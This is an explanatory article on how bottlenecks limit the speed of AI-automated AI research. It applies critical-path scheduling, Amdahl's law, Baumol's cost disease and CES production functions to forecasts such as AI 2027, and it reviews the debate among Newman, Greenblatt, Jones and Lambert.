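# How bottlenecks limit the speed of automated AI research

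## What does it mean for one stage to limit the speed of AI research?

AI research, which many companies and analysts call AI R&D, is the work of developing better AI models. It includes both finding improvements and engineering them into a working system. Since 2025, the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given a growing share of this work to their own AI systems, which now write most of the code and run many of the experiments.

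A bottleneck is a stage or input whose slowness limits the speed of the whole process. If AI does some of the work of AI research ten times faster, better models may not arrive ten times sooner, because the rest of the work still takes time. An experiment may need chips that are busy elsewhere, and a large training run can last for weeks however quickly its code was written. This reasoning about bottlenecks comes from project planners of the 1950s, and from a computer designer and an economist who both published in 1967.

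### How a new model comes about

Published descriptions of AI research differ in detail. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the tasks of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results, from those of research engineers, who write code, monitor experiments and gather data. In 2024, participants in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, described six areas of work, including two that are easy to forget, communicating and studying what others have done. Epoch AI's later list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is modeled on a US database of occupations and has more than sixty tasks. One can still follow a simplified research cycle from beginning to end.

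The cycle begins when researchers choose which ideas to test. A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text, or a change in how a model's internal parts connect, would yield a better model for the same money. There are always more such ideas than anyone can test, and skill in picking the promising ones is called research taste. In mid-2026, people still did most of this picking at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

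The next stage is writing the code to test the idea. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Meanwhile, other staff or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) collect and clean the data for the experiment.

Then the experiment can't start until chips are free. Companies train models on specialized processors, and each company owns or rents a limited number of them. The same processors may have to serve paying customers, test ideas and train the next big model. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, and training compute is the power used to train the model that results from them.

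When chips become available, researchers usually test the idea at small scale by comparing a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. Small tests save money but can mislead. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production, which only a larger and slower test could reveal.

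Someone must then analyze the results, decide whether the difference is real, and choose whether to drop the idea, repeat the test or try a bigger model. The results often suggest another experiment, so a team may repeat this inner loop many times before moving on.

Changes that survive go into the large training run, where thousands of chips train a single model for weeks or longer. People and agents monitor the run and fix problems. Epoch AI puts this work in its own category, which includes catching problems in a run early and keeping large clusters of machines healthy. AI can help a good deal with this work. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

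The large run produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. Part of post-training is instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center at Harvard defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

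The next stage is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and whether it could cause harm. The last stage is sign-off, a human decision required before work can proceed. Releasing a model usually needs sign-off, but sign-offs also happen earlier in the cycle, when a reviewer approves a code change or a manager allocates chips to a large run.

Developers then use the new model to work on its successor, often before the public can use it, as Toner and colleagues report. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms. In November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, while people still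 set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

In practice, research doesn't divide neatly into stages. Epoch AI considered sorting its tasks by phase of training but decided against it, partly because work such as writing experiment code is part of every phase. Many teams also go through the early steps at the same time, and within a team one person may prepare data while another writes code. Speeding up one of these jobs may not speed up the research, because another job running alongside it may still take as long as before.

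### Critical path and slack

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a way to handle such overlaps in engineering projects. In late 1956, the chemical company DuPont began to look into whether computers could help it manage these projects. Morgan Walker of DuPont worked on the question with James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand UNIVAC. They drew each job as an arrow and linked the arrows in the order in which the jobs had to happen.

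The calculation first works forward from the start of the project to find the earliest each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs before it ends. It then works backward from the end date to find the latest each job can finish without delaying the project. The time available for a job runs from its earliest start to its latest finish. Kelley and Walker called a job critical if it needs all of that time. If it needs less, the difference is its float, or slack, which is how late the job can run without delaying the project.

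Critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from the start of a project to its finish. This chain, called the critical path, is the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest possible time for the whole project. Delaying a critical job by a day delays the project by a day. A job with two days of slack can finish two days late without delaying the project, and finishing it two days early doesn't make the project end any sooner.

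### Amdahl's law

When all the steps of a job lie on one path, Amdahl's law gives the overall benefit of speeding up some of them. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) disputed the common expectation that the next great gains in computing would come from linking processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, which he called "housekeeping". This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose design might halve this overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. That would limit throughput to five to seven times the old rate, however many processors did the rest.

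Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Later writers supplied the formula, and its derivation takes two lines. Let the original job take one unit of time, and suppose that a share *p* of it now runs *s* times faster:

new time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

speedup = old time / new time = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks toward zero, and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*). UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a set of lecture notes from a university computing course, gives the same ceiling for a program that runs on ever more processors. If AI speeds up half of a job, the whole job can never go more than twice as fast. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of it, the ceiling is 10, and doing those nine-tenths ten times faster gives a speedup of only 5.3. Amdahl's own estimate follows from the same arithmetic. If housekeeping falls from 40 percent of the original time to 20 percent, the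 speedup is capped at 1/0.2, or 5. Cutting housekeeping to a third of its former size, about 13 percent of the original time, would raise the cap to 7.5.

The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, which is open to challenge. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a note accompanying the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential part can become negligible on larger problems, which makes using very many processors worthwhile. Researchers with AI help also take on extra work, in addition to finishing their existing work sooner. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says it would not otherwise have been done. Such extra work has its own value, but it brings the next model forward only if something on the critical path depended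 on it.

### A cycle of eighteen days

In a made-up example, a team takes 2 days to settle on an idea. Coding then takes 5 days, while data preparation takes 4 days in parallel. The experiment needs both the code and the data, and runs for 7 days. Analysis then takes 2 days and review another 2. The critical path runs through coding, so the cycle lasts 2 + 5 + 7 + 2 + 2 = 18 days. Data preparation has one day of slack.

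Now AI makes coding and analysis ten times faster and leaves everything else alone.

| Stage | Days before | Slack before | Days with AI | Slack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Coding | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Data preparation (alongside coding) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Experiment | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Analysis | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Review | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 18 | | 15.2 | |

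Amdahl's formula overestimates the speedup here. Coding and analysis made up 7 of the 18 days, and the formula reduces them to 0.7, which gives a cycle of 11.7 days and a speedup of 18/11.7, or 1.54. But although the code is ready after half a day, the experiment cannot start until the data are ready, which still takes 4 days. The cycle therefore lasts 2 + 4 + 7 + 0.2 + 2 = 15.2 days, and the actual speedup is 18/15.2, or 1.18. Of the 4.5 days that the team saved on coding, one shortened the cycle and the other 3.5 became slack.

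The arithmetic of Amdahl's law is correct, but it assumes that the steps run one after another, and this team ran two of them at the same time. Better coding tools would hardly help the team any more, because the cycle would still take 15 days even if coding and analysis were instant.

The bottleneck has moved. Before the team had AI, faster data preparation would not have shortened the cycle. Afterward, making that stage ten times faster as well would cut the cycle from 15.2 days to 11.7. The experiment would take as long as it did at the start, but its share of the cycle would rise from 39 percent to 60 percent. The value of speeding up a stage therefore depends on what the team has already sped up, and a list of bottlenecks from one year can be a poor guide to the next year's.

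Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company says it has already seen a similar shift in computer security. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the limit on cyber defense moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

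People disagree about how long bottlenecks can be cleared in this way. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected accelerating research to overcome each obstacle soon after it appeared, so that the gains would compound. On a rival view, which the report names after Amdahl's law, AI takes over coding and running experiments, but other tasks, such as devising whole new research programs, resist automation and keep the overall pace manageable. The list of tasks may also grow, because further progress may keep requiring new kinds of human contribution. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the matter in advance, since a bottleneck that nobody has met yet may not exist or may appear later. Amdahl faced a similar problem with sequential computers. He wrote of the remaining obstacles in their design that "if it were easy they would not have been left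 as bottlenecks," though he granted that engineers had already overcome one obstacle after another.

### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, published the same year as Amdahl's paper, the economist William Baumol (1967) made a similar argument to explain why city services, universities and theaters kept getting more expensive. He divided the economy into progressive activities, where output per hour of labor rises year after year, and nonprogressive ones, where it rises only occasionally. Manufacturing is progressive because the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how much labor went into it. Live performance is nonprogressive because a half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that labor.

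Wages in the two sectors cannot diverge forever, because workers can move between them. Suppose wages in both sectors rise by 2 percent a year, matching productivity growth in the factories. A factory's cost per unit stays the same, because each hour of labor costs 2 percent more and yields 2 percent more. An orchestra's cost per concert rises by 2 percent every year without limit, even though the orchestra is no less productive than before. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

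Buyers may then give up the expensive product, as the wealthy largely gave up stately houses, and the slow sector shrinks. Or they may insist on having both products in the old proportions, in which case labor has to move into the slow sector and the growth of the whole economy falls toward zero. In Baumol's equations, if each sector starts with half the workers, ten of every eleven workers must be in the slow sector by the time factory productivity has risen tenfold. Total output, which at first grew at half the rate of factory productivity, then grows at one-eleventh of that rate.

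In AI research, coding is now like the factory. As it gets cheaper, a growing share of a company's costs goes to whatever has not become cheaper, which may be chips or the time of its best researchers. A rising share of spending on chips therefore does not prove that companies have started to waste them.

Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect are easy to confuse. Amdahl's law gives the time a fixed job will take after part of it gets faster. The Baumol effect is about how shares of cost and labor shift over the years as productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others, and it allows for people changing what they buy in response. A research company can respond too, for example by thinking harder about each experiment and running fewer of them. How well that works depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

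### Shortages, waits and required decisions

A stage can be slow for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

Sometimes a shortage of one input limits the speed of research. Chips are the usual example in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues also treat human labor, data and the computing power that runs AI agents as inputs that can each run short while the others are plentiful. Adding more of the scarce input relieves the shortage, while adding more of another input helps only as far as it can substitute for the scarce one. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organization Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times faster than a person. Forethought found that computing power for experiments would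 probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in thinking.

Waiting time limits the speed of research, and more resources do not shorten it. Kelley and Walker allowed for this in their cost calculations, where a manager can pay to shorten a job, but only to a minimum they called its crash duration. They noted that a manager might be able to assign ten people to a job that has working space for only five. A long training run reaches such a minimum once it has as many chips as it can use well, because each step of training starts from the result of the previous one. A series of experiments also has a minimum duration if the team needs each result to design the next experiment.

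Finally, work may have to stop until a person makes a required decision. Kelley and Walker include the authorization of funds as a job in their diagrams, just like the delivery of materials, and a sign-off in AI research belongs on the critical path in the same way. Extra chips do not make it happen sooner. A company can hire more reviewers. It can also abolish the requirement overnight, unlike a chip shortage, but it then loses whatever protection the requirement gave. If the purpose of an approval is that a responsible person has looked, that person's time is part of the product, as the players' time is in a horn quintet, and a faster substitute does not deliver quite the same thing.

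A single delay can involve several of these limits. Suppose the seven-day experiment in the invented example spends four days in a queue for chips and three days running. Buying more chips might remove the queue and save up to four days, but it would not shorten the three-day run if the run already used all the chips it could. If the four days were instead spent waiting for a manager's approval, the new chips would save no time.

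### Researcher uplift and overall speedup

People often confuse two measures of how much AI accelerates AI research. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Overall speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. Overall speedup is normally smaller, because capabilities also depend on things other than researchers' work.

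The eighteen-day cycle can illustrate both. Assume that every cycle improves the company's models by the same amount. Shortening the cycle from 18 days to 15.2 then gives an overall speedup of 1.18. To find the researcher uplift, imagine the same staff without AI. Their own work took up 11 days of the original critical path, and the experiment took the other 7. To finish in 15.2 days, they would have to do those 11 days of work in 8.2, so the uplift is the 1.34 times faster they would have to work.

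An engineer on the team could also truthfully say that AI had made coding ten times faster. All three numbers describe the same company in the same month. Estimates for real companies can differ just as much. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a commentator's primer, compares an estimated tenfold speedup of research work at Anthropic with only a doubling in how fast its models' capabilities improve. AI assistance speeds up the research work directly, but it doesn't by itself supply more chips or data.

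## Can a slow stage be worked around?

In the eighteen-day cycle, the team ran the same experiments in the same way before and after AI arrived. Amdahl's law also assumes that a job keeps the same mix of steps and only their speed changes. But real teams adapt when code becomes quick to write. They can write more checks before each experiment so that fewer runs fail, or find a way to get the same answer from a smaller run. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work.

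### From fixed proportions to easy substitution

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of each input. Suppose two kinds of research work, *A* and *B*, each take up half of the original time, and the original amount of each is 1.

At one extreme, the two must come in fixed proportions, as frames and pairs of wheels do in a bicycle factory:

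output = min(*A*, *B*)

Ten times as much *A* is useless without more *B*. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.

The Cobb-Douglas function is more forgiving:

output = √*A* × √*B*

Each doubling of *A* raises output by about 41 percent, however scarce *B* is, so neither input sets a ceiling. Here σ is 1.

The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", includes both of these and the cases between them:

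output = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The formula approaches fixed proportions as ρ falls toward minus infinity, and Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches 0. Whenever ρ is below 0, increasing *A* alone raises output only up to a ceiling set by *B*. If the two kinds of work start with unequal shares, *p* and 1 − *p* replace the two ½ weights in the formula.

Now set ρ to −1, make *A* run *s* times faster and leave *B* at 1:

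output = (*p* × *s*^(−1) + (1 − *p*) × 1^(−1))^(−1) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's formula, so it is the CES function with σ = ½ if the time spent on each kind of work stays fixed, as when coders only code and analysts only analyze.

Amdahl's formula also applies when σ = 0 and time can move freely between tasks. Suppose one researcher does both jobs, and each result needs half a day of coding and half a day of analysis, in fixed proportions. When coding becomes ten times faster, a result takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 days, so the researcher produces 1/0.55, or 1.82, times as many results. The researcher now spends ten-elevenths of the day on analysis, which is also the slow sector's share of labor in Baumol's equations after a tenfold rise in factory productivity.

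The next table gives the speedup when half of the work becomes ten times faster. The figures in brackets give the maximum speedup, if that half became instant.

| Substitution | Time on each task fixed | Time moves to where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 (ceiling 1) | 1.82 (ceiling 2) |
| σ = ½ (ρ = −1) | 1.82 (ceiling 2) | 2.31 (ceiling 4) |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 (no ceiling) | 3.16 (no ceiling) |

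For a tenfold improvement, Amdahl's formula gives 1.82 and Cobb-Douglas gives 3.16, a modest gap. For a thousandfold improvement, they give 2.0 and 31.6. People who agree about how AI speeds up coding this year can therefore disagree widely about the effect of much stronger AI.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. For each milestone along the way, its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people alone would need to reach the next one with a fixed supply of chips, and then how many times faster the work would go with AI of that level. The forecast relies on four of these multipliers.

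The first milestone, a superhuman coder, is an AI that matches a company's best coder at 30 times the speed, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across a researcher's whole job. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one, and artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task. The last column below uses their numbers in Amdahl's formula to show how much of the original work could stay at human speed if everything else became instant.

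| Milestone | Multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next | Most work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | 0.05% |

The multipliers apply only to software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growing training compute, so they expect the overall speedup to be about half as large.

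Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster, because experiments would still have to run and people would still have to interpret them. Even the fivefold gain depends on working around these slow stages. Companies normally split their chips among several teams, partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With nearly instant code, a company could temporarily give all its chips to its most valuable project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. They guessed that it could also gain a factor of 1.2 to 2 by favoring research that needs only small experiments, another 1.2 to 2 by catching bugs before a run and stopping hopeless runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 by testing more variables in each run. Identical AI coders would share blind spots, which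 would reduce the gain somewhat. The combined estimate was a 5.8-fold speedup, and they settled on 5.

The multiplier of 25 starts with a workforce that thinks 30 times faster. Each worker would then have a thirtieth of the chips per hour of thought, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed from small informal polls that this would reduce the thirtyfold gain to sevenfold. They estimated that having 30 times as many workers would triple the pace, raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by 2.5, and the lack of diversity would cut it by about half, which gives 26. When they instead listed the gains one by one, as they had for the coder, they got 417 and rejected it because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to distrust the 5.8 that the same method gave for the coder. They extrapolated the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 from a survey of eight current or former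 staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They call their numbers guesses, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

### Newman's objection

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman criticized the multipliers soon after they appeared, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). His argument has four steps.

The estimates for humans working without AI add up to well over a century of work, which the forecast fits into about a year. This is possible only with speed multipliers in the hundreds and thousands.

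Newman points out that AI research involves many different activities, from cleaning data to trying out models by feel. He expects the list to grow, because training a model for a field such as legal analysis or business planning may require data, tests and experts specific to that field.

Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. If nobody has a good way to measure how well a model answers subjective questions, a company cannot quickly improve those answers, however fast it writes code.

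The activities that AI does not speed up limit how much faster research can go overall. In the discussion below the post, Newman imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at another 40, but gives little help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. A multiplier of 2,000 would allow only one unaccelerated hour in a working year of 2,000 hours. Newman called this "pricing to perfection", and noted that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

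The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI gives no help with the last ten activities and that doing better at the other 190 cannot make up for that.

### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered part of this objection. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but runs them no faster than people do. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because each experiment would be more informative. In the eighteen-day cycle, choosing ideas that are twice as good would double the pace of improvement, even though the cycle would still take eighteen days. Amdahl's formula leaves out this gain because it calculates the time needed for a fixed list of experiments, and good choices shorten the list.

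Newman replied that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity, so excellent choices in one activity will not make up for every gap in the others. For example, an excellent choice of training methods does not supply a missing test of writing quality. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them, and Anthropic's account of Claude in mid-2026 fits that order. AI may therefore be weakest at choosing experiments in the years when fast coding makes that skill most useful.

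One commenter suggested a different way around slow steps: a capable AI might avoid any line of research that needs months of experiments, and make its discoveries on small models that train quickly. The commenter compared this to the invention of aircraft. Evolution needed millions of years to produce birds, but people built far heavier aircraft in a fraction of that time because they never considered methods that take a million years. Newman answered that discoveries made on small models might improve some aspects of a model without improving other important ones.

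### Workers who are fast at everything

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest reply. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher works 30 times faster than the best human researcher and is at least as good at the whole job, including any task that would otherwise hold it up. In Newman's example, even if the AI is only as good as people at the ten awkward activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time. Those activities then take a thirtieth of 1 percent of the original time instead of 1 percent, so the ceiling on the speedup rises from 100 to 3,000.

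Greenblatt illustrated the point with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no experiments. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, mathematics should advance more than 1,000 times faster. The number of different activities in mathematics doesn't matter, because these mathematicians could already do them all or learn to.

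Newman conceded that he had misread the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of building a model fell outside that job. He later withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached. But he said he might now expect the milestones to take longer, because an AI that is superhuman at every part of the job is much harder to build than one that is superhuman at the central part. Greenblatt thought that such an AI would probably have to rival the best human experts at almost everything except vision.

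The objection therefore now applies to the period before AI can do every task. Newman's arithmetic still holds for the remaining tasks, and AI systems that work very fast but choose experiments badly may be of little use. Greenblatt accepted that this could slow progress toward a superhuman AI researcher. He also thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high, but that its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long, which partly offsets the error.

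His reply applies only to steps done by labor. A worker who thinks 30 times faster does not make a chip run faster. If AI did the 11 days of human work in the 18-day cycle 30 times faster, and the experiment still took 7 days, the cycle would last 11/30 + 7 = 7.4 days, a speedup of 2.4. Reaching AI 2027's multiplier of 25 would also require either about ten times as much improvement per cycle or much shorter experiments. A multiplier of 250 would require about a hundred times as much improvement per cycle.

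Greenblatt agreed that this was the real question, and that a bottleneck argument has to be about computing power. He guessed that much better research taste and flawless execution could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the best employee of an AI company is probably ten times better at using chips than the median one, so an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would be a hundred times better than that employee. Nobody has observed skill in that range, and he granted that the extrapolation looks aggressive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names a fixed supply of computing power and the months needed to train each new model as the two major obstacles that remain after full automation. It concludes that both would slow progress but plausible workarounds exist.

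### Weak links

Economists have studied a broader version of this problem for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) combines automation with Baumol's cost disease and concludes that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Economists now often call the slow parts of an economy weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

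Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied the idea to research itself. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Research output is a CES function of many tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks is ρ, which he writes as θ. A laboratory has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if the machine gives more output per dollar than a person. When machines improve, the laboratory can shift money toward the tasks that hold it back. If machines initially take a share *x* of the budget and then become λ times as productive, research speeds up by

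(1 − *x* + *x* × λ^(−*b*))^(−1/*b*), where *b* = 1 − σ

When σ is 0, *b* is 1 and this becomes Amdahl's formula, with shares of money in place of shares of time.

For his main examples, Jones sets ρ at −1 and the machines' share of research spending at one-third. Even infinitely productive machines would then speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25, because people would still do all the tasks they do today. Amdahl's formula gives a lower limit of 1.5 because it doesn't account for moving money from the machines' tasks to the people's. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, and the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

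Automating more tasks matters far more. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could become 4 times faster, or 225 times faster if they took over nine-tenths. By the same formula, AI 2027's multiplier of 25 requires machines to take over at least 70 percent of today's human tasks, and its multiplier of 2,000 requires almost 97 percent. The last figure is lower than the 99.95 percent in Amdahl's formula, but it still supports Newman's claim that very large multipliers need very broad automation.

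These limits assume that machines become infinitely productive at all their tasks, including running experiments, but AI learning to code does not improve chips in that way. Suppose instead that AI does all the human work for free, while experiments still take a third of the original budget. The lab could then spend its whole budget on chips and buy three times as many. At ρ = −1, research would go 9 times faster, or only 3 times faster if there were no more chips to buy.

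Greenblatt would object that good researchers not only add labor but also make each hour of computing more valuable by choosing better experiments. In the formula, this raises the scarce input, computing, as well as the plentiful one, labor. A ceiling of 3 is then multiplied by the factor by which better choices raise the value of computing. The model can represent this effect but doesn't determine its size.

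The value of ρ is also uncertain. Jones relies on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study measured how well people in a team substitute for each other, which may differ from how well machines substitute for people. Jones also suggests that if one important task becomes vastly faster and progress in the field does not explode, ρ is probably low. For example, his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up to match.

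A lack of explosive progress is good evidence of strong bottlenecks only when the accelerated task was a large part of the research. If a task makes up 1 percent of the work, speeding it up a billionfold would raise output by just 23 percent, even in a Cobb-Douglas model. Coding at AI companies may soon provide a better test than matrix calculations did, because it used to take up much of researchers' time.

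Jones expects the gains from AI to vary by field. Where thinking is almost all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments matter more, the gains could be modest. AI research resembles both, since its product is software but its ideas need testing on expensive machines.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

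Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI already improves AI, but doubts that the improvement will compound for long. He lists three conditions for explosive self-improvement: models must be able to keep improving their successors, each generation must bring a larger gain than the one before, and the process must not lose efficiency over time. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

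The first source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which a team must gain without making the model worse at other things. Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, which came after his essay, illustrates this well, because its agents' success on one measure did not carry over cleanly to production models. This is a strong argument about AI's limits today, but it has little bearing on an AI that matches the best researchers at combining ideas, which is the case Greenblatt had in mind.

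Lambert also expects more agents to bring more repetition and loss. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work could matter more in future than it has in the past, because automation may let research inputs grow extremely fast. AI 2027 already includes a large discount of this kind, since its thirtyfold increase in workers only triples the pace. Making agents faster does not add to this penalty, since one agent that thinks 30 times faster still has nobody to coordinate with.

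The last source of friction is human control over who gets the chips. Lambert thinks this slows improvement only slightly, but he doubts companies will hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI models without supervision. A company in a hurry could weaken this requirement for human approval.

Friction slows exponential growth but does not by itself make it linear. If each generation of AI loses half of its potential gain but still speeds up the next by 20 percent, growth remains exponential. It becomes linear only if the losses grow as the models improve. Lambert argues that they do, citing the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The evidence he quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is only distantly related to AI research. His forecast may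 be right, but the frictions he describes are equally consistent with slower exponential growth.

### A company with slower researchers

Because data is lacking, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

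| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Usual mix at a leading company | Among the world's 100 best |
| Computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp has ordinary human researchers. AutomatedCorp has more and better researchers, all AIs, who think 50 times faster than people and so get 50 years of thinking time in one calendar year. SlowCorp is roughly the reverse, with fewer, weaker and slower researchers than NormalCorp. They expect NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's yearly output in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that if SlowCorp's disadvantages would reduce progress at least tenfold, AutomatedCorp's advantages should increase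 it at least tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold. By the same argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

The CES function shows where this reasoning could fail. Suppose labor and computing each have a weight of one-half and ρ is −1. Making labor 50 times scarcer then slows research by a factor of about 25, while making it 50 times more plentiful speeds research up by a factor of just under 2. Under Cobb-Douglas, where σ is 1, the slowdown and the speedup are both by a factor of about 7, so the thought experiment is convincing only to someone who already thinks σ is close to 1.

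Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and illustrate it with a farm. A field given a hundredth of its usual water yields far less wheat, but one given a hundred times as much yields hardly any more. They doubt that AI research works this way, because the computing used for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and researchers kept finding good uses for the extra computing. They also see no reason why the present balance of people and chips should be special. If people were 50 times slower, we would now be asking whether researchers as fast as today's would make much difference.

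Computing grew gradually, however, and companies adapted to it. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one reader noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every researcher and no established way to use them. A company that had always worked with slow researchers would have automated more of its routine experiments and arranged its training runs to finish within a day. It would still lag behind NormalCorp, but by much less than a company whose researchers had suddenly become slow. Part of the tenfold loss therefore comes from imagining a sudden change, and automation would bring no gain corresponding to that part.

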